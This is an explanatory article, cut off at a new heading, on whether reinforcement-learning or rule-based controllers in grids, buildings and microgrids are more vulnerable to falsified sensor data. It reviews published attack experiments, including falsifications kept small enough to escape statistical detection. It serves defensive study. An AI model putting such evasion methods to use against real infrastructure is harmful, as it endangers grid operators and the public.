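# Learned and rule-based controllers in critical infrastructure: which is more vulnerable to falsified sensor data

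## Controllers, sensor readings and false data

Power grids, building heating and cooling, wind farms and traffic signals use automatic controllers, which are devices or programs that receive measurements and adjust equipment without human intervention. Engineers have traditionally specified a controller's behaviour as a formula, a threshold or an optimisation problem. Researchers now also train controllers from data or simulation, mostly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. This usually produces a neural network whose behaviour nobody specified directly.

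Learned and rule-based controllers both act on sensor readings, so an attacker who falsifies the readings can make either kind do harm even when all the equipment works as designed. Researchers disagree about which kind is more vulnerable, and the few groups that have tested the two side by side report conflicting results. Those results are hard to interpret without knowing which controllers each group compared, what it let the attacker do and what it counted as harm.

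### The control loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST for computers that run physical equipment, describes a control loop as sensors, a controller and actuators working together on a physical process, which control engineers call the plant. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* also includes the communication of readings and commands between the parts, which matters most for false data.

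In a rooftop solar system, for example, an inverter connects the panels to the grid. A sensor measures the voltage where the inverter joins the street's wiring, and a link carries the reading to the controller. The controller calculates how much reactive power the inverter should absorb or inject. Reactive power is the share of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work. Absorbing it counters a rise in voltage and injecting it counters a drop, as NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, explains. The inverter's electronics are the actuator, which carries out the command. The voltage on the street then changes, and the sensor measures it again.

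An attacker can falsify readings at the sensor, on the link to the controller, or in a device that relays the data. Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control*, studied the loop that adjusts power stations' output every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency. They point out that several common industrial protocols do not require authentication or encryption, and that an attacker who compromised a field terminal could send false data even where messages are authenticated. *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (2021), a survey, covers the same weakness in distribution networks, on the link between measuring devices and a central voltage controller that commands transformers and capacitor banks.

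All of this is false data injection, in which the attacker changes what the controller receives and leaves the plant alone. Corrupting the commands that leave the controller is a different attack. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) models both. In its equations, a corrupted command changes the physical voltage directly, while a corrupted reading changes it only through what the controller does next. The choice of controller might therefore matter, because a false reading is harmless until a controller acts on it.

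Real installations have several layers of control loops. A microgrid is a small network that can run disconnected from the main grid. The one in *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) has fast voltage and current loops inside each inverter, a droop rule above them that shares load between generators, and a secondary controller that removes the small errors droop leaves. A false reading in the top layer gives the layers below a wrong set point (target value), which they then track accurately. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) includes a case with a longer chain, in which false power measurements corrupt the operator's estimate of the grid's state and an optimisation program uses that estimate to produce wrong voltage commands.

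### Four kinds of controller

A droop curve turns one reading into one command by a fixed formula. In the version that Pantazis and colleagues use, the inverter does nothing while the voltage is close to nominal (the dead zone), responds in proportion to the error outside that zone, and levels off at full capacity. The US interconnection standard, IEEE 1547-2018, requires solar inverters and similar devices to support this kind of control, though according to NREL, whether to switch it on is a local decision. *Volt/VAR Curve & Ride-Through Settings Guidelines*, from the utility PPL Electric, makes it the default for every inverter-based generator.

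PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers add three terms, based respectively on the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports that they remain the most widely adopted controllers in industry, particularly at the lower levels of control. The integral term makes them accurate, but it also makes them follow a biased sensor. If a heating loop has a set point of 21 °C and its sensor reads 2 °C too high, the integral term keeps cutting the heat until the sensor reads 21 °C and the room is at 19 °C.

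At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to forecast how the plant will respond to different sequences of actions. It picks the best sequence that stays within stated limits, carries out the first action, and starts again with fresh readings. A falsified reading gives the forecast a wrong starting point, so the plant may violate the limits even when the forecast stays within them. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) presents an MPC built to withstand false data. In a simulated building, this controller tracked a power target with over 25% less error than an earlier MPC built for the same purpose.

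Most of the learned controllers here are neural-network policies, which map sensor readings to actions. During training, the network acts on a simulated plant and receives a reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over time. Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, trained such policies for a microgrid with four generators. Each network took in its generator's voltage and frequency at the present and previous time steps and put out a reference voltage. Everything else, including the droop rule, the inner loops and the frequency control, was still hand-built. The weights are usually frozen after training, so a deployed policy is also a fixed formula, though it is very long and no engineer chose it.

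Not all hand-built controllers are rule-based. Droop curves and PID loops are rule-based because they apply fixed arithmetic to the readings. MPC is also hand-built, but it uses a model and solves an optimisation problem at every step. Most published comparisons are between RL and MPC. *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas, 2020), for instance, tests the two on a model of an aircraft's fuel tanks. An engineer can learn little from its result about the droop curve in a rooftop inverter.

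The rival controller in the microgrid study is called MPC, but the equations Shereen and colleagues give for it are a feedback formula in which the reference voltage changes at a rate proportional to the generator's distance from nominal plus its difference from its neighbours. The formula includes no forecast or optimisation, so the controller is rule-based by the definitions used here.

Many designs combine learned and hand-built parts. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways to add RL to a building's controls: it can tune an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work together with MPC, or choose the set points that a conventional loop then follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (Roberts, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy that shifts the breakpoints of inverters' droop curves, so a rule still turns voltage into power and the network only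 adjusts the rule. The attacker in that study rewrites other inverters' settings, which is not false data injection. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) does test controllers under false data, but the two it compares, RL-PID and RL-MPC, are both hybrids.

### Notation

Write s for the true state of the plant: the actual voltages, temperatures or flows. The attacker adds a falsification δ, so the controller receives s + δ. The controller is a function π, and its action is

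a = π(s + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε.

The plant's next state then depends on the true s and the action a. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change to a reading that a study allows. When s is a list of readings, each usually has its own limit. The attacker may pick a new δ at every time step.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed this set-up for RL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, but π can just as well be a droop curve as a neural network. They impose the budget because the problem becomes trivial if an attacker can report anything. The budget also makes practical sense, because wild readings tend to trip the plant's bad-data checks. The attack takes place after training; tampering with the rewards during training is a separate problem, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*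 (2021) makes clear.

### A worked example

Engineers express voltage "per unit" (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value. Take a droop curve with no dead zone that absorbs nothing at 1.00 p.u. and the inverter's full capacity at 1.05, with a straight line between. The share of capacity it absorbs is

(reading − 1.00) / 0.05,

capped at 100%. Below 1.00 the curve is a mirror image and the inverter injects.

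Now let the true voltage be exactly 1.00, so that the right action is to do nothing, and let the attacker add 0.03. The reading is 1.03, and the inverter absorbs 0.03 / 0.05 = 60% of its capacity. The same curve gives other errors at other voltages:

| True voltage | δ | Reading | Correct command | Actual command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.03 | 1.03 | nothing | absorb 60% |
| 0.96 | +0.03 | 0.99 | inject 80% | inject 20% |
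| 1.05 | −0.05 | 1.00 | absorb 100% | nothing |

In the last row, the attacker has suppressed a response that the street needed, which can be worse than triggering an unnecessary one. The error is 60 percentage points in both of the first two rows. Away from the cap, the response is linear, so the error depends on δ and not on the plant's actual state.

Those are the commands at the first instant, before the plant responds and the true voltage changes. Suppose full absorption would lower the street's voltage by 0.02 p.u. In the first row, the voltage falls, the reading falls with it, and the inverter absorbs less, until it settles at about 43% of capacity with the true voltage at 0.991. A controller with an integral term on the same inverter would keep increasing absorption to bring the reading back to 1.00. The reading never gets that low, so the inverter ends at full capacity with the true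 voltage at 0.980. Both controllers are rule-based and face the same plant and the same δ, but the deviation is more than twice as large with the integral term.

A controller's settings affect its vulnerability as much as its type does. In the simulated network of Pantazis and colleagues, nominal voltage is 230 V and the droop curve is far gentler, reaching full absorption only at about 260 V. A reading 3% too high at nominal voltage would call up about 22% of capacity there, compared with 60% on the curve above. The gentler curve also responds less to real voltage problems. Dead zones, in which the controller does not respond to changes in its readings, involve a similar trade-off. *Adaptive Voltage Regulation for Solar Power Inverters on Distribution Systems* says the standard default makes the curve less sensitive to its set point but manages voltage fluctuations less well.

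### What the attacker knows and does

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the controller's formula and settings, or the weights of its network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the controller, or a copy of it, and observe the outputs. An attacker with no access to either can still build a substitute controller and develop an attack on it that may also work on the real one.

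A "weak" attacker in one paper can know much more than a "black-box" attacker in another, because papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows beyond the controller. In the microgrid study, Shereen and colleagues call an attacker "strong" who knows which controller the operator uses and "weak" who does not. But even the weak attacker knows the layout of the network, the electrical parameters of its lines and filters, and the gains of the inner loops. In their study of frequency control, the attacker also knows which attack detectors the operator runs.

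How the attacker uses the budget matters just as much. If random noise is centred on zero, much of it cancels out over time. A sensor fault, such as a stuck or drifting gauge, persists, but nobody has chosen it to cause harm. In an optimised attack, the attacker chooses each δ to do the most harm from the current state. Against the droop curve above, the attacker can simply hold the reading high when the true voltage is already low, and low when it is high. A neural network's response to a small change can vary from one state to the next, so the attacker has to search for the most harmful δ, either by following the network's gradients (how its output changes with each input) or by training a second RL agent that is rewarded for causing damage.

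Evidence about one kind of false sensor data does not carry over to other kinds. Ahmed and colleagues found their reinforcement learning controllers more robust than model predictive control under sensor noise and persistent faults. However, no attacker chose the noise, so the finding does not show how the controllers compare under optimised attacks.

The two studies define a "random" attack differently. In the frequency study, the attack draws each falsification evenly from −ε to +ε, so its average is zero. In the microgrid study, it draws from 0 to ε. With that study's voltage budget of 0.1 p.u., the attack adds noise on top of a steady bias of +0.05 p.u. A bias that size would be enough to drive the droop curve in the worked example to full absorption at nominal voltage, before the plant responds.

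### Measuring harm

Studies in RL usually measure lost reward, which is the total a controller earns with unaltered readings minus the total it earns under attack. Power engineers prefer physical quantities. Shereen and colleagues report the largest voltage deviation for the microgrid and the largest frequency deviation, in hertz, for the wider grid. For a wind or solar plant, the natural measure is lost power. Many inverters have a rule that cuts solar output when voltage climbs too high, so a false high reading can waste generation without endangering anything.

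Another approach is to check whether the attack pushed the plant past a limit. Pantazis and colleagues call their network safe if every customer's voltage stays within 5% of nominal and no inverter exceeds its capacity. *False Data Injection Attack on Electric Vehicle-Assisted Voltage Regulation* (2022) counts the times voltage falls below 0.95 p.u. This count doesn't distinguish a drop to 0.949 from a drop to 0.80. Recording the maximum deviation would show that difference, but not how long the deviation lasted.

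These measures can rank the same two controllers differently. In the microgrid study, a generator at 0.81 p.u. receives a reward of −0.19 for that time step, but at 0.79 p.u. it receives −20, about a hundred times worse for a further drop of 0.02 p.u. An attack that pushes one controller just far enough to incur the larger penalty therefore looks severe when measured by reward but minor when measured by voltage. The learned controller was also trained on this reward, while a hand-built controller was not designed to maximize it.

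Comparing controllers only by the reward they lose under attack can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem with three states in which the best policy under accurate readings earns nothing once an attacker swaps the readings around. A policy that acts at random loses no reward because it never used the readings, so by this measure it is the more robust controller. A sensible comparison therefore reports each controller's performance both with and without an attack.

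### What "more vulnerable" has to mean

A study can show that one controller is more vulnerable than another only if it holds the rest of the loop fixed. The plant must be the same, because a command that would upset a weak network barely moves a stiff one. The attack budget must also be the same, and its size relative to the plant's tolerances matters. A budget of 0.1 p.u. is twice the 5% band that counts as normal operation in the microgrid's reward, and a ranking at that budget may not hold at 0.01 p.u.

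Attacker effort is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing controllers. In the electric-vehicle study, two attacks were tested on the same voltage-regulation scheme. The one that ignored lost data packets caused 26 under-voltage incidents, and the one that accounted for them caused 47. If a researcher used the weaker attack on one controller and the stronger attack on an equally vulnerable one, the latter would look nearly twice as vulnerable.

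Researchers usually try to make the comparison fair by attacking both controllers with the same algorithm and the same computing time. The microgrid study does roughly this, training its attacking agents for 20,000 simulated episodes. This equalises the attacker's effort, but the search may still come closer to the worst case for one controller than for the other. For a droop curve, a researcher can often work out the worst δ by hand. For a neural network, the damage found is only a lower limit on the damage possible, so a low figure may mean that the controller is robust or that the search stopped too soon.

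## The case that learned controllers are more vulnerable

Chen, Arnold and colleagues make the fullest case that learned controllers are more vulnerable to falsified sensor data in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021). They trained reinforcement learning controllers and built a model predictive controller for the same simulated grids, then falsified the readings by 5%. The reinforcement learning controllers lost far more reward than the model predictive controller.

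Their explanation starts with the known vulnerability of neural networks to small, carefully chosen input changes, which can change the output a great deal. They add that an RL controller learns about the grid's limits only through penalties. Blacking out the simulated grid during training only reduces its reward, and nothing guarantees that the trained controller will respect the limits, whereas an MPC has them written into its optimisation.

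False readings also corrupt an MPC's forecasts, which weakens the argument about limits. In *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a standard MPC running a simulated building worked perfectly with accurate readings but missed its power target by a wide margin with false ones. The argument about networks is stronger.

### How small falsifications add up

Call a controller's sensitivity to a reading the amount its action changes per unit of change in that reading. Write g₁, g₂, … gₙ for its sensitivities to n readings. For small falsifications, the action changes by about

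Δa ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An attacker who can move each reading by up to ε does best by choosing the sign of every δ so that all the terms push the action the same way. The action then shifts by

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|),

and to first order no attack within the budget can shift it further.

Suppose a network reads 40 sensors with a sensitivity of 0.5 to each, and an attacker can change each reading by up to ε = 0.05. The attacker can then shift the network's action by 0.05 × 40 × 0.5 = 1.0. If actions run from −1 to 1, that is enough to move the network from no output to full output. The same attacker can shift the action of a rule that reads one sensor with a gain of 2 by only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, even though the rule is four times as sensitive to its sensor as the network is to each of its own.

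Tests with random noise do not reveal this difference. If each falsification is drawn uniformly between −0.05 and +0.05, most of the terms cancel, and the network's action has a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the rule. An engineer who tested both controllers this way would think them roughly equally vulnerable and miss the tenfold gap under an optimised attack.

Learned controllers tend to read more sensors. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a thermostat needs one sensor per zone, whereas black-box models become more widely applicable as a building gains sensors. Training also does little to limit how strongly a network responds to unusual combinations of readings. Neighbouring voltages usually rise and fall together, so training may never include a state where half of them rise and half fall. In that case, training would not correct a network that responds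 sharply to such a state.

But a network need not be this sensitive. With a sensitivity of 0.05 to each of its 40 readings, the network above would shift by 0.1, the same as the rule. Engineers can also design for low sensitivity. For example, the learned heating and cooling system in *From Data to Valves* (2026) includes a forecaster with a provable bound on the influence of any single corrupt reading. Rules can also be highly sensitive. The droop curve in the earlier worked example has a gain of 20, so falsifying its input by 0.05 shifts its command by 1.0.

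The argument also depends on the attacker controlling all 40 sensors. An attacker who controls only one can shift the network by 0.025 and the rule by 0.1, which reverses the ranking. The argument depends, too, on a separate limit for each reading. If the limit instead applies to the combined size of the falsifications (the square root of the sum of their squares), the network's shift falls from 1.0 to about 0.16, not much more than the rule's.

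The number of inputs gives the attacker an opening, but its size depends on the particular network and rule and on the attacker's access, so it has to be measured by experiment.

### MPC against two learned controllers

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the controllers regulated voltage on two simulated grids by setting the output of generators, inverters and storage. The smaller grid was a toy network with 6 buses (the nodes where lines, loads and generators meet) and synthetic demand. The larger was the IEEE 39-bus network, a standard test case, with real-world data. The learned controllers were trained with two common RL algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and A2C (advantage actor-critic). The MPC used a simplified model of the grid.

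The attacker had only black-box access to the controller, did not know the grid's equations and could not touch the equipment. The attack program used the controller's outputs to estimate which way to push each reading to change the controller's action as much as possible. This took less than half a second per step. Chen and colleagues describe their 5% budget as a cap on the combined size of the changes, but their published search procedure limits each reading separately. By the arithmetic above, which limit applies could make a large difference.

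The reward is a penalty for lost energy, overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 200 test samples.

| Grid and controller | Accurate readings | Random noise | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus, MPC | −0.67 ± 0.9 | −0.71 ± 0.9 | −0.73 ± 0.9 |
| 6-bus, PPO | −0.13 ± 1.2 | −3.11 ± 4.2 | −5.91 ± 5.0 |
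| 6-bus, A2C | −0.31 ± 0.6 | −0.76 ± 1.1 | −3.06 ± 1.4 |
| 39-bus, MPC | −1.41 ± 0.7 | −1.55 ± 0.8 | −2.44 ± 0.9 |
| 39-bus, PPO | −2.91 ± 1.1 | −1.72 ± 1.8 | −15.44 ± 12.5 |
| 39-bus, A2C | −1.42 ± 1.0 | −2.22 ± 2.1 | −8.21 ± 6.1 |

On the small grid, both learned controllers beat the MPC when the readings were accurate but did much worse than it under attack. The MPC's loss there, 0.06, is too small to distinguish from chance. On the larger grid, the MPC's penalty grew by about 70% under attack, but PPO still lost about twelve times as much reward as the MPC, and A2C nearly seven times as much.

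The standard deviations are large, and for PPO on 39 buses the standard deviation is nearly as big as the mean, so the damage varied widely between samples. With 200 samples, this does not cast doubt on the ranking of the averages. It is a more serious concern that Chen and colleagues used only three random seeds, which makes it hard to know how much another round of training would change the figures.

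Two of the noise results fit the theory badly. On 39 buses, random noise improved PPO's reward from −2.91 to −1.72. Chen and colleagues do not explain this. Most likely, the policy was already poor (its penalty on accurate readings was twice that of the other two controllers), so noise could lead it to better actions. On 6 buses, noise alone did half as much damage to PPO as the optimised attack. If the damage came mainly from many small falsifications adding up, noise should have done much less. A policy that fails under plain noise may just be badly trained, which is a problem with that policy and not with learned control in general.

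In a second attack, Chen and colleagues tried to push the power flow on one chosen line towards its limit. On average the MPC kept a larger margin than either learned controller. In one example on the 6-bus grid, the falsified readings led the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand, and the line feeding it was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours, which is physical harm as well as lost reward.

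Their other task was controlling grid topology, which means switching lines and rearranging connections at substations to keep power flowing. It comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions for automatic grid operators. Under the optimised attack, an RL agent's average reward fell from 202 to 42, and its average survival fell from about 18 time steps to 5. The test did not include a hand-built controller for comparison, and the agent was already weak, since it lasted only about 18 steps on accurate readings.

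The topology test suggests a second way for a network to fail. The agent scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues found that the top scores were very close together, so a tiny change in the readings can change which action the agent takes. Two actions with nearly equal scores may involve lines in different parts of the grid, so a small error in the scores can cause a large error in the action taken.

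Of these experiments, only the voltage test directly addresses whether learned controllers are more vulnerable than hand-built ones. It included only one kind of hand-built controller, and Shereen and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their microgrid.

### Competition winners under attack

Chen and colleagues attacked agents they had trained themselves, so better agents might hold up. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) attacked the best agents available, two winners and a third-place finisher from the 2020 L2RPN competitions. People often cite this work alongside Chen's, but here the attacker disconnects power lines and the agent's readings stay accurate.

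Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, rewarding it for every loss the grid agent suffered. The attacker could cut only about a sixth of the lines, and at most one every 50 time steps. Each scenario lasted up to 864 five-minute steps, or three days. The KAIST and PARL grid agents had won separate competitions. On the larger of two test grids, the KAIST agent lasted an average of 738 steps without attacks, 55 with random line cuts, and 35, or about three hours, against the trained attacker. The PARL agent's survival time fell from the full 864 steps to 7.

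These are dramatic numbers, but I would not count them as evidence that *learned* controllers are fragile.

The attacker that Pan and colleagues trained against the KAIST agent also cut the survival of the third-place agent, which works differently, from 451 steps to 98. They conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical rather than the quirks of one agent. Losing a critical line would be hard for any controller to handle, and they did not test a hand-built one.

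The winners were not purely learned either. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, the winner of the second competition included a hand-written rule that returns the grid to its standard layout whenever conditions are safe. Skill on an undisturbed grid also does not guarantee robustness. The KAIST agent far outscored the third-place agent in normal operation but did worse than that agent against the attacker that had trained on KAIST.

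Adversarial training recovered part of the lost performance. Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST agent further while a fixed, already trained attacker cut lines. The agent then survived 333 steps (about 28 hours) against a trained attacker, up from 46 (about 4 hours) but still well short of three days. It also performed better without an attack, completing every test scenario. Training against random line cuts did not help, and the resulting agent lasted only 24 steps against the trained attacker.

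The hand-built controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) did well in a later version of the challenge, completing 189 of 208 test scenarios while an opponent attacked lines. It combines optimisation with short simulations of what each action would do. However, the opponent followed a fixed protocol and did not learn to exploit the controller. The controller also benefited from a rule that cancels an attack in a region where one of the attackable lines is already disconnected. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would have fared against Pan and colleagues' attacker.

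### Some learned controllers are much more robust than others

Learned controllers vary widely in design, and *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), a master's thesis, shows how much the design matters. The task is demand response, in which buildings shift their electricity use to relieve the grid. An RL agent decides when to charge and discharge one building's battery, using 31 inputs such as the weather, the time, the electricity price and the battery's charge. The attacker falsifies those inputs to make the building use more power.

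Broda-Milian first attacked an agent that picks from a fixed list of charge and discharge levels. An attack that aimed only to change the action succeeded at nearly every step, yet most performance measures worsened by only around 5%, because the agent usually moved two or three places along its list, to a similar charging rate. Counting changed decisions would therefore have overstated this agent's vulnerability. In the topology task, by contrast, neighbouring scores can belong to completely different actions.

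A stronger attack forced the worst possible action at every step and more than tripled the building's electricity use. It required large falsifications, moving the most heavily altered input by an average of 29% of its range. Broda-Milian then designed an intermediate attack that tries only to turn charging into discharging or the reverse. When allowed to change each input by up to 5% of its range, this attack reversed 26% of the decisions of the agent with fixed levels. It reversed 96% of the decisions of an agent that could choose any rate and was trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC).

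To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the action list, Broda-Milian trained a third agent with PPO, the first agent's algorithm, and let it choose any rate. This agent was also much less robust than the agent with fixed levels. Overall, fixed levels cut the effect of attacks by about three quarters and left normal performance almost unchanged. The third agent needed a different reward and 80 times as much training to reach similar electricity use, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the action list. Still, using fixed levels made a bigger difference here than the difference found in many comparisons of learned and hand-built controllers.

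#### Detection

Broda-Milian also tested whether an attack can do real harm without standing out in the data. He cut the maximum change to 3% of each input's range, left the clock and solar-generation readings alone, and kept every value physically possible. A statistical test comparing a year of falsified inputs with a year of true ones no longer detected a difference. Under this attack, the SAC agent's building used nearly 10% more electricity. Of the attacks on the agent with fixed levels, only one passed the same test, and it raised consumption by 3%.

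In both cases the building still used less power than it would have with no battery controller. An attacker who had trained an imitation of the agent by watching its inputs and actions needed larger falsifications to eliminate that benefit, about 6% for the SAC agent and 13% for the agent with fixed levels. Falsifications above 3% were statistically detectable.

The statistical test helped the defender by using the true readings for comparison, which no real operator would have, but it also helped the attacker by ignoring the order of the inputs. When Broda-Milian compared the changes from one hour to the next, the falsified data did stand out, because the attack falsified each hour's data without regard to the hour before. That comparison still needed a long series of readings, and an attacker might need only a few hours at peak demand to cause trouble on the grid.

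#### Retraining

Broda-Milian also retrained the fixed-level agent against an attacker that was learning at the same time, which made such attacks almost harmless. The retrained agent relied more on the clock, which the attacker could not falsify, and less on the battery's charge and the building's current demand, so it performed somewhat worse in normal operation. Several other attacks did less additional harm to the retrained agent, but in some cases it still used more electricity than the original agent under the same attack.

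When the attacker's budget during training was too large, the agent learned never to charge or discharge the battery, which made it immune to false readings but useless. The SAC agent's training collapsed. Engineers therefore cannot assume that adversarial training will work for every learned controller.

The thesis measures every score against a building with no battery controller, so it doesn't compare learned controllers with hand-built ones. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the paper version, adds that the available attack tools restricted the agents to a single building's battery. It is an open question whether fixed levels would help as much with many devices.

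### Newer tests on energy controllers

Adversarial training looks considerably better in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026). The paper's RL agent controls inverters, batteries, capacitor banks and transformer taps on the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard model of a distribution grid. The attacker knows the agent's weights and can change every voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u., twice the 5% deviation the study allows for actual voltages.

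Without an attack, the ordinary agent allowed 650 voltage violations over 50 simulated days. A simple attack that takes one step along the network's gradient raised this to 3,000, and a stronger attack that refines its falsifications over 20 steps raised it to 5,437. The simple attack nevertheless reduced the agent's reward more. It changed 92% of the falsified readings by the maximum allowed, compared with 44% for the stronger attack. Since the stronger attack caused more violations with smaller changes, size alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a falsification is.

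After training against the stronger attack, the agent had no violations under either attack, and its reward on accurate readings was slightly better than before. An agent trained only against the simple attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the stronger one. This matches what Pan and colleagues found with random line cuts, where training against a weak attacker left agents vulnerable to a strong one.

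The repair is more complete than in Pan and colleagues' work, perhaps because a controller that learns to discount false readings still has an intact grid to work with, while one facing a cut line does not. But Chung and Zhang tested the agent with the same kinds of attack and the same budget they used in training, not with an attacker that learns over time, like Broda-Milian's. The ordinary agent was also a weak baseline, with 650 violations even when its readings were accurate.

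Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, adapt Chen and colleagues' attack to agents that relieve overloaded lines. They cap falsifications at 10%, because earlier researchers reported that a grid's own state-estimation checks miss changes up to that size. As well as lost reward, they measure how often the agent changes its decision, how different the new decision is, and how long the grid survives. They also identify which individual readings most often change the decision when falsified. Operators could use this to decide which sensors to protect first, and it tests the sensitivity argument much more directly than total reward does.

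All of these results come from simulation, and learned controllers do not always perform as well on real equipment. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), an RL controller beat a rule-based one over 90 simulated days, with a total penalty of 1,345 against 1,839, but did worse over three days on the real plant, with 297 against 95. The study did not involve falsified data, but it gives a reason to be careful with robustness figures from a simulator, whether or not they favor the learned controller.

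*DynaTrust-VVC* (Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Chung and Zhang's test for a hand-built rule under false data. It simulated ten solar inverters on the same 123-bus network. The core of each inverter's controller is a droop rule that reads only the local voltage. Each attack lasted four hours and was either a steady bias, a slow ramp or a replay of old readings at one inverter, or a bias of −0.035 p.u. at three inverters at once. With no defence, an average of 99.6% of the network's buses stayed within 5% of nominal voltage.

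That figure is not comparable with the 5,437 violations because the attacks were so different. Rafy and colleagues falsified at most three inverters' readings, using simple patterns not optimised to cause harm. Chung and Zhang used an optimised attack that could alter every voltage reading on the network, by nearly three times as much as Rafy and colleagues did. A fair test would run the droop rule under Chung and Zhang's attack, or their agent under the three-inverter bias, but neither group did this.

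## The case that learned controllers are more resilient

A hand-built controller always responds to a given reading the same way, so an attacker who knows its formula can plan around it. A learned controller is harder to predict, and training can teach it to respond less to readings that do not fit together. Shereen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this view. In their simulated microgrid, attacks on hand-built controllers moved the voltage 2 to 3.5 times as far as attacks on learned ones. They conclude that operators have an extra reason to adopt learned control.

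### The microgrid experiment

The microgrid has four generators and two loads, operates at a nominal voltage of 380 V and is not connected to the main grid. Each simulated run lasts 1.2 seconds. Only the droop rule acts for the first 0.2 seconds, and then a secondary controller adjusts the generators' reference voltages to restore the nominal voltage. The average load varies by up to 20% from run to run, and the load fluctuates by up to 5% within each run.

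Shereen and colleagues compared four secondary voltage controllers and left the microgrid's other controls unchanged. The first, which they call MPC, is the feedback formula described earlier. It uses each generator's own readings and its neighbours'. A variant, MPC-R, discards neighbours' readings that are unusually high or low. It needs a better-connected communication network than this microgrid has, so in practice it used only each generator's own readings. The two learned controllers were sets of neural networks, with one network per generator. One controller was trained with PPO and the other with A2C, for 25,000 runs each. Shereen and colleagues also tried the RL algorithms SAC and DDPG, but dropped them because the results were unsatisfactory even without an attack.

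The attacker could change every generator's voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u. (38 V) and its frequency reading by up to 0.6 Hz. The attacker was also an RL agent, and its reward was the negative of the generators' total reward. Shereen and colleagues trained five attackers against each controller and used the best one. The table shows the largest voltage deviation in each run, averaged over the four generators and 50 runs.

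| Controller | Voltage readings used | Largest deviation (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | own and neighbours' | 0.166 |
| MPC-R | own only | 0.133 |
| A2C | own only | 0.068 |
| PPO | own only | 0.048 |

In volts, that is 63 V for the MPC and 18 V for PPO. Only PPO's average stayed inside the 5% band that counts as normal operation. MPC-R, which ignores readings from neighbouring generators, closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between MPC and PPO. This suggests that relying on those falsified readings was not the main reason the MPC did badly.

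The damage grew roughly in proportion to the voltage budget. Each extra volt of falsification added more than a volt of deviation with the hand-built controllers and less than a volt with the learned ones. There was no sign of any network responding wildly to a tiny change, which fits the earlier sensitivity calculation, since each network here has only four inputs.

The learned controllers did better than the MPC regardless of how many generators were attacked. For almost every controller, falsifying the readings of two generators did nearly as much damage as falsifying all four, so an operator would gain little by securing only half the sensors.

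### Accumulated error

Random falsification of the hand-built MPC's readings did more damage than optimised attacks on the learned controllers, and the MPC's formula suggests why. Leaving aside its reactive-power terms, the MPC keeps changing the reference voltage until the readings return to nominal, so it follows a biased sensor just as an integral term does. If every reading is too high by the same amount, the differences between neighbours cancel and the true voltage ends up too low by that amount. The random attack's average bias of +0.05 p.u. therefore lowers the true voltage by the full 0.05 p.u. A constant falsification of 0.1 p.u. would push the voltage off by about 0.1 p.u. without any optimisation by the attacker. The trained attacker reached 0.166 p.u. because it could also vary the falsification over time and between generators.

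The learned controllers do not accumulate error in this way. Each network sets the reference voltage directly from the two latest sets of readings, so a constant falsification shifts its output by a limited amount. In the solar inverter example, the integral term more than doubled the deviation because it accumulated error.

Much of the gap in the microgrid could therefore come from accumulation rather than learning. A hand-built controller that sets the reference voltage directly from the present reading would have tested this, but Shereen and colleagues did not include one. Without accumulation, such a controller would leave a small error when loads change.

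A network could also appear resilient because it barely uses its readings. With such moderate load changes, it might still keep the voltage within the normal band. Shereen and colleagues do not report how strongly their networks responded to true changes in voltage. A test with larger load changes would show whether the networks were regulating the voltage well or just responding weakly.

### Does randomness protect the learned controllers?

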